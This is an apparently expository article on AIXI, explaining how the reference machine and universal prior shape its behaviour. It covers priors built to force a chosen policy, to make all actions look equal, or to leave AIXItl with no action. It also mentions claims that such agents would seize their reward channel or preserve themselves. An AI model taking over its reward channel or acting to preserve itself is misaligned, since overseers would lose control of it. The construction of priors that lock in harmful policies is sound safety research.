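# How the choice of universal prior shapes the safety of AIXI and related agents

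## AIXI, universal priors and the reference machine

AIXI is a mathematical model of an agent that learns about an unknown world while acting in it to collect as much reward as it can. Marcus Hutter, a computer scientist, introduced it in 2000 as an account of ideal machine intelligence with unlimited computing power. The agent considers every environment that a computer program could describe, gives each one a starting weight, revises the weights as evidence comes in, and takes the actions with the highest expected reward under the weighted mixture. No computer can run AIXI, but it is useful because its short, exact definition lets people prove results about its behaviour, including some that bear on whether such an agent would be safe.

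The starting weights make up a universal prior. They usually favour simple environments, meaning those with short programs, but the length of a program depends on the programming language. In the theory, the language is represented by a reference machine, which is a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can imitate every other computer. The choice of machine causes a limited number of mistakes in an agent that only predicts, but it can determine what an agent that acts will do for the rest of its existence.

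### The interaction loop, value and horizon

At each time step, the agent sends an action to its environment, which returns a percept consisting of an observation and a reward. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) gives the example of a robot whose actions are motor movements and data packets, whose observations come from cameras and other sensors, and whose reward comes from a human supervisor or from a module that checks whether the robot has reached a goal. The sequence of actions and percepts so far is the history. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every possible history, and an environment is a rule that gives probabilities for the next percept, given the history and the latest action.

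These definitions leave out assumptions that most work on reinforcement learning makes. The next percept may depend on the entire past, and the environment may contain traps that the agent can never escape. The definitions still make the strong assumption, which Leike calls dualism, that the agent is outside the environment and influences it only through its actions. This is accurate for a chess program but not for a robot, whose computer is part of the world it acts on.

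Rewards lie between 0 and 1. Their sum over an endless future could still be infinite, so the theory discounts them. A discount function attaches a weight γₜ to the reward at step t, and these weights have a finite sum. The value of a policy in an environment, after a given history, is the expected discounted reward from then on, divided by the discount weight that remains:

V = E[γₜrₜ + γₜ₊₁rₜ₊₁ + …] / (γₜ + γₜ₊₁ + …)

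The division keeps value between 0 and 1, where 1 means full reward at every remaining step and 0 means no reward at any of them. A policy is optimal for an environment if it attains the highest possible value after every history.

The discount determines how far ahead the agent effectively looks. This effective horizon is the number of steps after which only a given small fraction of the discount weight remains. Under geometric discounting, where each step counts for a fixed fraction of the step before, the horizon is constant. With a factor of 0.99, the next 459 steps carry 99 per cent of the remaining weight. If the weight falls off as 1/t², the horizon grows with the agent's age, and at step t about the next 99t steps carry the same share. The agent can also be given a finite lifetime, after which rewards count for nothing.

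### Environments as semimeasures

Unlike an ordinary probability model, a program can stop producing output. It may print a few symbols and then compute forever without printing another, and no general method can tell in advance which programs will do so. The theory therefore uses semimeasures. A semimeasure ν assigns to each finite string x a number ν(x), the probability that the output begins with x, and ν(x) must be at least the sum of ν(xa) over all possible next symbols a. If the two are equal for every string and the empty string has probability 1, ν is an ordinary probability measure. Otherwise, some probability is missing. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, mention two interpretations of this shortfall, the end of the environment and the death of the agent, though their theorems need neither.

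AIXI's class of environments contains all lower semicomputable semimeasures that take the agent's actions as an additional input and in which percepts cannot depend on actions the agent has yet to take. "Lower semicomputable" means that some program can produce an endless series of rising estimates that converge on the correct probability, although nobody reading the series can tell how close the latest estimate is. The class is defined this way because the probability that a machine fed random bits will print x can be estimated in the same manner. One can run all inputs in parallel and add up the probability of those that have printed x so far. The total can only rise, but an input that has printed nothing yet might still print x later.

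The class contains every environment whose probabilities a program can compute. Leike argues that it probably includes the one humans live in, since quantum mechanics and general relativity are both computable theories and nothing suggests that the physical universe is uncomputable. The class is also countable, because one can list its members by listing the machines that generate them, so a prior can give every member a positive weight.

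### The universal mixture and its weights

A universal prior w gives each environment ν in the class a weight w(ν) greater than zero, with a total of at most one. The universal mixture, written with the Greek letter xi, is the weighted sum:

ξ(percepts | actions) = Σ w(ν) · ν(percepts | actions)

The agent uses ξ as its model of the world. After each percept it applies Bayes' rule, which increases the weight of environments that gave the percept a high probability relative to those that gave it a low one. If an environment gave the percept zero probability, its weight becomes zero and stays there.

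The standard weights are w(ν) = 2^(−K(ν)), where K(ν) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment's number in the list, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that prints that number and halts. An environment with a shortest description of 20 bits gets a weight of about one in a million, and each further bit halves the weight. The mixture can also be defined by feeding the reference machine a program generated by coin flips, so that a particular program of length l comes up with probability 2^(−l). The mixture is then the probability that a random program, given the agent's actions, produces the percepts. Leike and Hutter treat the two definitions as equivalent, though the resulting numbers need not be identical.

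The reference machine determines the prior's weights because it determines which descriptions are short. *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (Sunehag and Hutter, 2011) illustrates the effect with a closed box that holds an apple, an orange or a carrot. Suppose a binary code uses its first digit to separate fruit from vegetables and a second digit, needed only for fruit, to separate apples from oranges. Someone who is indifferent about each digit then gives the carrot a probability of 1/2 and the apple and the orange 1/4 each. If the code instead has three letters, one for each object, someone who is indifferent among the letters gives each object 1/3. The person knows the same things about the box in both cases, so the probabilities differ only because the codes do.

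Universal machines are less arbitrary than fruit codes because any of them can imitate any other machine when given the right prefix, a piece of translation software placed in front of the program. If the prefix that makes machine U imitate machine T is l bits long, each program for T becomes a program for U that is l bits longer. A description's shortest program is therefore at most l bits longer on U than on T, and the weight it contributes shrinks by a factor of at most 2^l. That weight stays above zero but can become very small, because nothing limits l.

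AIXI is an optimal policy for the universal mixture ξ, just as AIMU is for a known true environment μ. At least one such policy exists if rewards are bounded, the discount is summable, and the sets of actions and percepts are finite. When several actions tie for best, the agent may take any of them. Hutter's original agent used the weights 2^(−K). Leike and Hutter extend the name to an optimal policy for any universal mixture, so there is a version of AIXI for each universal prior.

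There are many universal priors, because the definition requires only that each weight be positive. Leike and Hutter prove in a short lemma that if ξ is a universal mixture with lower semicomputable weights and ρ is any environment in the class, however strange, then 0.999ρ + 0.001ξ is also a universal mixture. An agent with this prior gives every environment some weight but starts out almost certain that it is in ρ.

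### Why the machine hardly matters for prediction

For decades, the standard reply to worries about the reference machine has been the invariance theorem. It states that for any two universal machines U and U′, the Kolmogorov complexities of every string under U and U′ differ by at most a constant c. To prove this, we use a translation program that lets U run software written for U′. If we put it in front of the shortest U′ program for a string x, U prints x, so the complexity of x under U exceeds its complexity under U′ by at most the length of the translation program. Swapping the machines gives the same result in the other direction. The theorem is useful because c depends on the pair of machines and never on x, so for long and complicated strings it is a small share of the total complexity.

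The theorem matters most for prediction. Ray Solomonoff, who founded the theory in the 1960s, considered an observer who cannot act, but only sees a sequence one symbol at a time and forecasts the next. His forecasting rule M is a universal mixture over sequences. In 1978 he proved a bound on its total error. The argument below, for a sequence of bits, uses inequalities that Leike sets out.

Suppose the bits come from a computable probability distribution P. Since P is one of the ingredients of M, with weight 2^(−K(P)), every string x satisfies M(x) ≥ 2^(−K(P)) · P(x). Take logarithms: ln(P(x)/M(x)) is at most K(P) · ln 2, no matter how long x is. The expected value of this logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution lies from another, and it splits into a sum with one term for each bit. A result known as Pinsker's inequality then relates each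 term to the forecast for that bit: the squared difference between M's probability and the true probability is at most half the term. (M is a semimeasure, so one first rescales its forecasts to add up to one. Rescaling can only raise M(x), which leaves the first inequality intact.) Adding up over all bits gives

total expected squared error ≤ (ln 2)/2 · K(P) ≈ 0.35 · K(P).

The left side sums the errors over an infinite sequence and the right side is a fixed number, so the errors must tend to zero. If we change the reference machine and the translation program is 100 bits long, K(P) rises by at most 100, so the bound on the total error over the whole sequence rises by at most about 35.

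For a deterministic sequence, the bound above also limits the number of wrong guesses. A wrong guess means that M gave the correct bit a probability of at most one half, which is a squared error of at least one quarter. The number of wrong guesses is therefore at most four times the bound, or roughly 1.4 per bit of program length. Leike gives the same figure. The 100-bit translation program thus adds at most about 139 wrong guesses.

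The choice of reference machine has such a small effect on prediction loss because the bound on that loss depends only on the logarithm of the true environment's prior weight. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) state in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* that, in general, the total prediction loss of a Bayesian mixture is at most proportional to the logarithm of one over this weight. A prior that cuts the weight by a factor of 2^100, a number with 31 digits, raises the bound by an amount proportional to 100.

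Even in prediction the guarantee is limited, because the constant can be enormous. Leike points out that this rules out any machine-independent guarantee over a finite stretch of time. If the translation program is a billion bits long, a predictor could be wrong for an impractically long time. Its total error is still finite, but that no longer holds once the agent begins to act.

### Why the bound does not carry over to action

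Part of the result survives. Let π be any policy, and let the true environment μ be any member of the class. Running π in μ produces one probability distribution over histories, and running π in the mixture ξ produces another. The second is at least w(μ) times the first, because ξ includes μ with weight w(μ). By a theorem that David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962, the two distributions over the entire remaining future therefore converge with probability one as the history grows. Value is the expectation of a quantity between 0 and 1, so the value the agent expects from π differs from π's true value by at most the distance between the two distributions, which goes to zero.

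This is on-policy convergence, and it holds for every universal prior. In the long run, AIXI's estimate of the value of its own behaviour becomes accurate. The theorem requires the true environment to be in the class of lower semicomputable environments. AIXI is not itself lower semicomputable, so a world that contains a second AIXI falls outside this class. Meulemans and colleagues explain that the first agent's forecasts in that world need not converge.

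The larger limitation is that the theorem compares expected and true value only for the agent's "own behaviour", meaning the policy it follows. The theorem does not rule out that another policy is far better. An observer who only predicts avoids this problem because the sequence does not depend on the observer's beliefs and eventually provides evidence against each false one. An acting agent uses its beliefs to choose which evidence to collect, so a false belief can keep it from collecting the evidence that would correct that belief.

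An example with two slot machines shows this. Machine A pays 1/2 on every pull, and the agent knows it. Machine B, which the agent has not tried, either always pays 1 or always pays nothing. With a geometric discount factor of 0.9, staying with A forever has a value of 0.5. The agent could instead pull B once and then keep to the better machine. If B pays 1, the value is 1, a gain of 0.5. If B pays nothing, the value is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, a loss of 0.05. Trying B is therefore worthwhile when the odds that it pays 1 are better than 1 to 10.

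If "B pays 1" and "B pays nothing" have programs of equal length on the reference machine, the odds are even. The agent pulls B immediately and learns from that one pull which hypothesis is true. So an agent of this kind does explore whenever exploring has the higher expected reward. On a reference machine where every program for "B pays 1" is ten bits longer, the odds become 1 to 1,024, and the agent pulls A.

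The agent pulls A at every later step too. Each pull yields 1/2, as both hypotheses about B predicted, so Bayes' rule leaves their odds at 1 to 1,024. Sunehag and Hutter derive this feature from a principle of consistency over time: an observation eliminates the environments that contradict it and leaves the relative belief in the others unchanged. Postponing the experiment doesn't help, because the calculation will be the same at the next step. If B is in fact the good machine, the agent forgoes half of the attainable reward forever, even though on-policy convergence holds and its forecasts of its own reward are always perfect.

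Ten bits would have added at most 3.5 to the total squared error in pure prediction. An observer with the same prior who watched someone else play B would have corrected the belief after one pull.

A more patient agent will try B at longer odds, but for any fixed discount factor below one, some number of additional bits keeps it on A. In this example, a trial becomes worthwhile when the odds exceed one minus the discount factor. An agent with a factor of 0.9999 would therefore try B at any odds better than 1 to 10,000, so ten additional bits would no longer deter it, but fourteen would.

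The example alone does not show that AIXI fails this way, because AIXI weighs infinitely many environments, including some in which the payouts of A carry information about B, so playing A can change its beliefs about B. Leike and Hutter prove that a sufficiently bad universal prior can still keep AIXI on any slot machine that pays a nonzero expected reward. Their "dogmatic" prior puts most of its weight on an environment that pays nothing forever once the agent departs from a chosen policy. The difficulty of the task does not explain the failure, since slot machines are the simplest problems in reinforcement learning. Leike remarks that it is easy to write down rules that come close to the best in the long run. One such rule, which uses no prior, pulls a machine at random with probability 1/t at step t and otherwise pulls the one with the best average so far.

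Leike and Hutter conclude that there can be no invariance theorem for AIXI. The invariance theorem for Kolmogorov complexity still holds, and it limits how much the prior weights can differ between reference machines. But even a limited difference can lead one agent to try an action that another never tries, and after that the two agents see different evidence.

AIXI's behavior depends on its prior, which makes it harder to use AIXI to reason about safety. People have argued from the model that a sufficiently capable agent would take control of the channel that delivers its reward, that it could learn what humans value if its designers set it up to do so, and that it would act to preserve itself. Each of these claims might hold for every universal prior or only for some.

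## Priors that make AIXI obey, idle or stop caring

A claim about AIXI holds for every universal prior only if it holds for the worst of them. Leike and Hutter constructed two very bad universal priors in 2015, and Leike added a third in his thesis the following year. Under the dogmatic prior, the agent follows a policy that someone else picked in advance. Under the indifference prior, all actions look equally good to it. The third, the Gödel prior, leaves AIXItl, a computable relative of AIXI, without any action to take.

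### The dogmatic prior

Let π be any computable policy, ξ any universal mixture with lower semicomputable weights, and ε any number between 0 and 1. Leike and Hutter prove that there is another universal mixture, ξ′, under which π's next action is the only optimal one whenever the agent has followed π so far and ξ still gives π an expected value above ε. Under those conditions, AIXI with ξ′ keeps following π, however it breaks ties.

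The theorem doesn't require π to be a good policy. π could be to play chess well, to drive in circles or to do nothing. The name "dogmatic" refers to how the agent follows π, whatever π is, because it expects something terrible to happen if it deviates.

The proof adds an environment, ν, to the mixture. While the agent's actions match π, ν produces percepts with the probabilities that ξ assigns to them. Once an action differs from π, ν returns a blank observation and a reward of 0 at that step and every later one. A program can estimate ν's probabilities from below, because it can do so for ξ and can compute π to check each action against it. So ν belongs to AIXI's class of environments, and a universal prior may give it any positive weight below one.

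The new mixture is

ξ′ = ½ · ν + (ε/2) · ξ

This is a universal mixture because ξ has a positive weight in it. The weights ½ and ε/2 add up to less than one, which the definition allows. Only their ratio, 1 to ε, affects the agent's choices.

Suppose now that the agent has followed π through some history h. By Bayes' rule, the weight of ν after h is

½ν(h) / (½ν(h) + (ε/2)ξ(h)) = 1/(1 + ε)

because ν copies ξ as long as the agent obeys, so ν(h) and ξ(h) are the same number and cancel. The result does not depend on h. The weight of ν is 1/(1 + ε) at the start, and it is still 1/(1 + ε) after a million obedient steps, whatever the agent has seen. The remaining weight, ε/(1 + ε), stays with ξ.

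The value of a plan under ξ′ is the average of its values under ν and ξ, using these weights. Let V be the value that ξ gives to π after h. Under ν, π has the same value, since an obedient agent gets the same rewards in both. Following π is therefore worth V under ξ′, and the theorem assumes that V is greater than ε. Any other action is worth 0 under ν and at most 1, the highest possible value, under ξ. Since ξ has weight ε/(1 + ε), deviating is worth at most ε/(1 + ε) under ξ′, which is less than ε and so less than V.

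The argument does not depend on the discount function. A more patient agent is more willing to try the unknown slot machine B, but patience does not help here, because an agent in hell gets no reward for the rest of its future, however long that is.

The proof also shows why learning about B from A's payouts cannot make AIXI leave A. ν copies all of ξ, including the environments that link the two machines. The agent may learn through these environments that B would pay well in an ordinary world, but its confidence that leaving A leads to hell does not change.

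### An agent that does nothing

Let ε be 0.01, and let π be the policy that always takes a null action, such as keeping a robot's motors still. Then ν has weight 1/1.01 ≈ 0.9901, and ξ has the remaining 0.0099. Suppose the idle robot receives a reward of 0.05 at each step and has learnt to expect this, while under ξ the best plan that involves moving would bring 0.9.

AIXI with the mixture ξ alone would move immediately. With ξ′, staying still is worth 0.05 and moving is worth 0.0099 × 0.9, or about 0.0089, so the robot stays still. It does the same at every later step as long as its expectations remain the same, forgoing an eighteenfold increase in reward.

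With ε = 0.01, the agent considers hell 100 times as likely as the ordinary mixture ξ. It leaves π only if another policy is at least 101 times as valuable under ξ. Since value never exceeds 1, this cannot happen while π's value is above 1/101, or about 0.0099. The theorem's threshold of 0.01 is this limit rounded up slightly.

The same proof works if we replace the null action, which may look safe, with a harmful policy. The agent would then carry out that policy as persistently as the robot stands still.

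### Why experience does not correct the agent

The agent would soon find out that it is not in hell if ν were constructed more crudely. Suppose that, instead of copying ξ, ν gave a reward of exactly 0.01 for each null action and zero forever after any other action. A robot that stood still and received 0.05 would rule out ν after one step, because ν assigned that reward a probability of zero. The robot would then be free to move.

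We can repair the example by changing what happens to an obedient agent. Imagine an agent that prints "I am stupid" at every step. Its prior gives a small weight ε to an ordinary universal mixture. The rest goes to an environment that behaves exactly as the ordinary mixture would while the agent prints the sentence, but sends it to hell, where reward is zero forever, once it prints anything else. Every percept it receives while printing the sentence is equally likely under both hypotheses, so these percepts never change the hypotheses' weights. The agent believes that disobeying would send it to hell, not that it is already there, and it could test this belief only by disobeying.

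A supervisor could try to break the habit by withholding reward. If ε is 0.01, this works once the agent expects less than about one per cent of the maximum reward from printing the sentence and much more from doing something else. If ε is one in a billion, the supervisor has to be almost perfectly consistent. If a cosmic ray accidentally triggers a full reward once in a hundred million steps, an agent that expects this to continue values its habit at ten times ε and so keeps printing the sentence.

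The agent otherwise learns normally. Its beliefs about the ordinary world improve with experience, because ν and ξ both use the same evidence. By on-policy convergence, its estimate of its own future reward also becomes accurate. Someone who tested the agent only by comparing its forecasts with what happened would therefore eventually find nothing wrong.

The agent also acts correctly by its own beliefs, as people do when they refuse to test a poison on themselves, and nobody thinks those people should explore more. But people know about poisons from chemistry and from what happened to others, whereas the dogmatic agent's belief comes entirely from the choice of reference machine, and the agent cannot use its own evidence to check whether that belief is well founded.

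The problem resembles Pascal's mugging, in which a tiny probability of an enormous payoff dominates an agent's decisions. Ignoring very improbable hypotheses is one proposed remedy, but it would make the dogmatic agent worse. All the agent's rewards lie between 0 and 1, so no payoff is enormous, and it considers hell about 99 per cent likely. If it ignored everything below one per cent, it would discard the ordinary mixture, which is its only reason ever to leave π.

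The agent's belief is stable while it obeys, but a single departure from π stops that belief from influencing its actions. After the departure, every action is worth 0 under ν, so the agent does whatever is best under ξ, even if it gets no reward at first and becomes more confident that it is in hell. If it receives any reward above 0, Bayes' rule eliminates ν. An operator could therefore stop this prior from controlling the agent by forcing it to take one step off π, but this would not work for a prior that reserves hell for some later departure.

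### Complete obedience for a limited time

In the theorem, the agent obeys π only while it expects a value above ε from doing so. Leike and Hutter also show that a suitable prior can remove this condition for any chosen number of steps. With a geometric discount factor of 0.99, for example, the first 459 steps carry 99 per cent of the total discount weight. There are finitely many possible histories of up to 459 steps. After each of them, π has a positive value under ξ, because ξ includes an environment that produces exactly that history and then gives full reward forever. We can therefore choose an ε below the lowest of these values.

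With this threshold, the agent follows π for 459 steps whatever happens, even if it never receives any reward. Its later actions affect less than one per cent of its value as measured from the start, so that value differs from π's by less than 0.01 in every environment, including those that no program can compute.

This kind of obedience requires a much stronger bias than the robot's, but if there are only two possible percepts, about one additional bit of bias per step is enough. A program that lists 459 percepts and then gives full reward needs about 459 bits, plus an overhead that grows very slowly with the number of steps. Under the standard weights, the value of π after any history of 459 steps is therefore at least about 2^(−459), reduced by a factor for the overhead.

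If the agent has a finite lifetime, the same argument covers all of it and works for any policy, because a program can store the policy's actions over finitely many steps in a table. For every policy, there is therefore a universal prior that makes it the only optimal policy for the agent's entire life. Leike and Hutter summarise the result as "With Finite Lifetime Every Policy is an AIXI".

### Where the dogmatic prior fails

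The condition on value is the most general limit of the theorem. If π does badly enough, the agent has almost nothing to lose and will stop following it. The condition applies to the value the agent expects from π, which can differ from the true value early on. A run of low rewards in the first few steps could therefore lead the agent to abandon π even if π would have done reasonably well later. A smaller ε makes this less likely, and the agent's estimate of π's value becomes more accurate over time.

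In many tasks, a poor policy still earns well above the threshold. Leike and Hutter give the example of a sequence prediction task with a reward of 1 for each correctly predicted bit and 0 for each error. Suppose π predicts every third bit correctly and the rest wrongly. Its average reward is 1/3, far above 0.01, so AIXI with the corresponding dogmatic prior keeps following π and does worse than random guessing, which would earn 1/2.

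This result is surprising because universal priors do best at prediction. If the sequence is computable, the agent learns to forecast it almost perfectly, since each reward reveals whether the last prediction was right and therefore what the bit was. The agent then knows the next bit but predicts the opposite when π would, because it expects hell if it gives the correct answer instead.

Leike and Hutter note, citing a theorem Hutter proved in 2005, that an agent succeeds at this task if it cares only about the next reward. They explain that such an agent is too hedonistic to be deterred by any threat of hell. When π is about to make a wrong prediction, obeying it brings almost no reward at this step, and an agent with a one-step horizon does not care that π will be right later. With ε = 0.01, the agent departs from π once it is about 99 per cent sure that π's next prediction is wrong. From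 then on it behaves like an ordinary AIXI, so it predicts well.

The dogmatic prior also depends on the agent giving some probability to hell. In a Markov decision process, the next percept depends only on the latest percept and action. The process is ergodic if the agent can always get back from one situation to any other, so that no mistake is permanent. Another of Hutter's theorems from 2005 shows that if an agent's mixture contains only ergodic Markov decision processes and the agent's effective horizon grows without limit, the value of its policy converges to the best attainable value, whichever positive weights its prior gives to these environments.

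The growing horizon is necessary, because slot machines are ergodic and yet the agent with a fixed horizon never tried machine B. If the horizon grows without limit, the reward an agent might lose in one experiment shrinks toward zero as a share of future reward, so any fixed chance that the experiment helps is eventually enough to justify it.

Leike stresses that this theorem restricts the agent's mixture, not just its actual environment. An AIXI in an ergodic world still has hell environments in its class, and a dogmatic prior can give them nearly all the weight. The agent can then get stuck in any loop of states that provides a nonzero expected reward, even though it could leave safely.

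The problem also affects Bayesian agents with smaller classes of environments. The 2015 proof requires the class to contain ν, which copies the entire mixture, and a smaller class may not. A version in Leike's thesis avoids this requirement by pairing each environment with a twin that behaves identically while the agent follows π and gives zero reward forever after any departure. The prior multiplies each original environment's weight by ε and transfers the rest to its twin. With ε = 0.01, the twins hold at least 99 per cent of the total weight.

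Evidence against an environment counts equally against its twin, because the two differ only after the agent departs from the policy. Even once the agent has learned almost everything about its world, the twin of the correct environment will still be at least 99 times as probable as the correct environment itself. Leike concludes that dogmatic priors threaten any Bayesian agent whose class includes environments with irreversible mistakes, if one may choose the weights freely.

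### The indifference prior

The indifference prior removes the agent's reason to prefer any action over another. It requires a finite lifetime of m steps. Suppose the agent has two actions, 0 and 1, and let U be an ordinary reference machine. Leike and Hutter define a machine U′ that reads the first m bits of every program as a key. At each step, U′ swaps the agent's action for the other one if the key bit for that step is 1, and leaves it unchanged if the bit is 0. It then runs the rest of the program on U, with the resulting actions as input.

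To see why this produces indifference, suppose that the agent lives for one step and that some program on U gives a reward only if the agent presses a button. On U′ this program has two versions, one with the key 0 that rewards pressing and one with the key 1 that rewards not pressing. The two versions have the same length and hence the same weight, so together they give pressing and not pressing the same expected reward. The same is true of the two versions of every other program.

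For m steps there are 2^m keys, all of the same length. Whatever sequence of actions the agent chooses, the keys turn it into each possible sequence exactly once. The probability of any series of percepts is a sum over all keys, so it is the same for every sequence of actions. All policies therefore have the same value and are optimal. The construction also works for more than two actions if they are numbered in a circle and the key shifts each action by some number of places.

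The agent stays indifferent whatever it experiences, because each step uses a new bit of the key. Suppose it has pressed the button a hundred times and received a reward each time. An ordinary AIXI would have good reason to press again. Under the indifference prior, however, this history contains no information about the next key bit, so the agent expects the same reward whether or not it presses.

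The agent's actions then depend entirely on the rule for breaking ties, which the definition of AIXI leaves open. An agent that always takes the lowest-numbered action would repeat it for life. Another rule might produce a useful policy or a dangerous one, regardless of what consequences the agent expects. The dogmatic prior, by contrast, makes one policy strictly better than all others, so the tie-breaking rule has no effect.

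Leike and Hutter point out that the machine must match the agent's lifetime. If the agent lives longer than m steps and the machine stays the same, the theorem no longer applies, because actions after step m reach the program unaltered. The first m actions still make no difference, because summing over keys cancels their effect on all later percepts, including those after step m. With a 459-bit key, an agent with an infinite lifetime and a discount factor of 0.99 would thus be indifferent about its first 459 actions, and those steps carry 99 per cent of the total discount weight.

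The construction needs very long programs, because each one has to contain the key. Leike and Hutter consider the machine unnatural for this reason, and note that pure prediction has a similar problem. If every program is longer than m bits, the bound on a predictor's errors allows an error at each of the first m steps.

### The Gödel prior

AIXI is uncomputable, so Hutter also defined AIXItl, a version that a computer could run in principle. It considers only policies that programs of at most l bits can compute in at most t steps per action. Each program outputs an action and an estimate of the value its policy will achieve, and AIXItl follows the program with the highest estimate.

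A program could easily overstate the value of its policy, so AIXItl accepts only programs proven never to do so. Before acting, it goes through all proofs up to a fixed length n in some formal system. It keeps a program if one of these proofs shows that, after every possible history, the value the program reports is no higher than the true value of its policy under ξ. Leike uses Peano arithmetic, the standard set of axioms for the natural numbers, as the formal system.

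In 1931 Kurt Gödel proved that a consistent formal system as strong as Peano arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. Leike builds the question of whether Peano arithmetic is consistent into the reference machine. Let q be a program that derives one consequence of Peano arithmetic after another and halts if it finds a contradiction. To produce the output for step k, the modified machine U′ first runs q for k steps. If q has halted by then, U′ outputs a promise of 2. Otherwise, it runs the original program on U.

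If Peano arithmetic is consistent, then q never halts, so U′ always gives the same output as U. A promise of 2 would be too high, because value cannot exceed 1. A proof that some program never promises too much on U′ would therefore show that q never halts, and hence that Peano arithmetic is consistent. Peano arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, so no program passes the test, however large t, l and n are, and AIXItl has no policy to follow.

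Peano arithmetic can prove that the two machines agree at any particular step. For step 1,000, it is enough to run q for 1,000 steps and see that it has not halted. AIXItl, however, requires a single proof that covers all steps. A stronger formal system might prove that Peano arithmetic is consistent, which would make this machine harmless. But Leike's construction works for every formal system that cannot prove its own consistency, so one could build a new machine around the stronger system.

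Unlike the other two constructions, the Gödel prior leaves every probability unchanged. U and U′ always produce the same output, so they define the same mixture, and an uncomputable AIXI would behave identically with either. AIXItl fails because it needs proofs about the machine, and whether it can find them depends on how the machine is described. Leike also argues that AIXItl is needlessly complicated, because simpler computable approximations require no proofs and, unlike AIXItl, converge to nearly optimal behaviour under ξ as they get more computing time. The Gödel prior doesn't affect these approximations, but the dogmatic and indifference priors remain a problem for both AIXItl and AIXI.

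### How close the bad machines are to ordinary ones

One measure of how contrived a machine must be to produce such priors is the length of the compilers, or translation programs, between it and an ordinary machine. Leike gives upper bounds on these lengths for all three constructions. In the table, U is the ordinary machine and K is the length of the shortest description on U, so K(U) is the length of the shortest program with which U can imitate itself. The constants do not depend on the policy, the threshold or the lifetime.

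| Prior | Bits needed to run U on the bad machine | Bits needed to run the bad machine on U |
|---|---|---|
| Indifference, lifetime m | m | K(U) + K(m) + constant |
| Dogmatic, policy π and threshold ε | −log₂ ε, rounded up | K(U) + K(π) + K(ε) + constant |
| Gödel, with Peano arithmetic (PA) | 0 | K(U) + K(PA) + constant |

For the dogmatic prior with ε = 0.01, the entry in the middle column is 7 bits. A machine with this property checks the first seven bits of a program. If they are all zeros, it runs the rest of the program normally. Otherwise it runs the rest in the same way but gives reward 0 forever once the agent departs from π. This rule applies to 127 of the 128 possible beginnings. The machine is still universal, because any ordinary program runs normally with seven zeros in front of it. Under this prior, departing from π is worth at most 1/128, or about 0.0078, so the agent follows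 π whenever it expects a value of at least 0.01 from doing so. For a predictor of a deterministic sequence, the same seven bits would add at most about ten wrong guesses.

The dogma gets stronger quickly as bits are added. Ten bits are enough for a threshold of one in a thousand, and twenty for one in a million. The compiler also has to contain a description of the policy, which can be long if π is complicated, but "always choose the null action" takes only a few bits, as does the number 0.01. The rest of the compiler's length is the bits needed to imitate U plus a constant, and neither depends on the policy.

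A limit on compiler length could therefore exclude the indifference prior for long lifetimes, since a lifetime of 1,000 steps needs a 1,000-bit key. It would be much less effective against a dogmatic prior with a simple policy, because the compilers between the two machines are short in both directions. It would not exclude the Gödel prior if applied in the direction where the compiler has length zero. Leike and Hutter think that machines of this kind should count as unnatural, but requiring short compilers does not by itself distinguish them from ordinary machines.

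## What remains of the claim that AIXI is optimal

Hutter proved that AIXI is optimal in several senses, whichever universal prior it uses. The proofs therefore apply to a robot whose prior makes it stand still for fear of hell as much as to an agent with a sensible prior. Both count as optimal because one of these criteria holds for every policy, and the others measure AIXI's performance using its own prior.

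### Pareto optimality

A policy is Pareto optimal in a class of environments if no other policy does at least as well in all of them and better in at least one. Hutter (2002), in *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures*, proved that AIXI has this property. A policy's value under the mixture ξ is the sum of its values in each environment, weighted by the environment's prior weight. If a rival did at least as well as AIXI in every environment and better in some environment ρ, its sum would exceed AIXI's, since ρ has a positive weight. This is impossible because AIXI maximises value under ξ.

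Leike and Hutter showed that every policy, not only AIXI, is Pareto optimal in AIXI's class of environments. For example, if a robot that never moves were not Pareto optimal, some rival policy would do at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. The two policies must act differently at some point, so there is a history h that both can reach, after which the robot stays still and the rival moves. The class includes an environment that produces the percepts in h whatever the agent does, then gives reward 1 forever if the next action is to stay still and 0 forever otherwise. Both policies collect the same rewards during h, so the rival does worse overall, which contradicts the assumption that it does at least as well everywhere. If the policies first differ at step 10 and the discount factor is 0.99, the robot's value is higher by 0.99⁹, or about 0.91.

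A program for this environment only has to store h and one action, so the environment is computable even if the policy is not. Leike and Hutter call such environments "buddy environments". For any policy and any rival, the class contains a buddy environment in which the policy earns more reward than the rival. Buddy environments need only finitely many states, so the result also holds for much smaller classes. Leike later extended the result to policies that act at random, by rewarding an action that the policy is more likely to take than its rival is.

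In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2007), Hutter describes Pareto optimality as a necessary condition but does not claim it is sufficient. He adds that one might accept a small loss in a few environments for a large gain in many, and therefore also considers balanced Pareto optimality. A policy has this property if no other policy achieves a net gain over it when the gains and losses in all environments are multiplied by their prior weights and added up. Many policies fail this test, but which ones fail depends on the weights, and therefore on the reference machine.

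### Legg–Hutter intelligence

The same weighted sum serves as a measure of intelligence. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, started from the informal definition that intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They turned it into a score, written with the Greek letter upsilon:

Υ(π) = Σ w(ν) · (value of π in ν)

Legg and Hutter's intelligence measure uses the standard weights 2^(−K(ν)), so simple environments count for more. It covers only computable probability measures and limits the total reward in each environment to 1 instead of discounting it. Leike and Hutter use AIXI's full class of environments and discounted value.

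Expected reward under a mixture is the weighted sum of expected rewards under its components, so Υ(π) is the value of π under ξ before any interaction. AIXI maximises this value by definition, so no agent scores higher. Leike shows that a policy is balanced Pareto optimal exactly when it has the maximum score, so this property is not separate evidence that AIXI is optimal.

Every agent scores strictly between 0 and 1, because the class contains a heaven, where the reward is always 1, and a hell, where it is always 0. An agent that minimises expected reward under ξ gets the lowest score. Building this agent is as hard as building one with the highest score, because reversing the rewards would turn the minimiser into a maximiser.

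### A test that depends on one action

Let ν be an environment in which the reward is always 1 if the first action is α and always 0 if it is β. The mixture 0.999ν + 0.001ξ is universal, so we can use it to score agents. A policy's score is 0.999 times its value under ν plus 0.001 times its value under ξ. Every deterministic policy therefore scores above 0.999 if it begins with α and below 0.001 if it begins with β.

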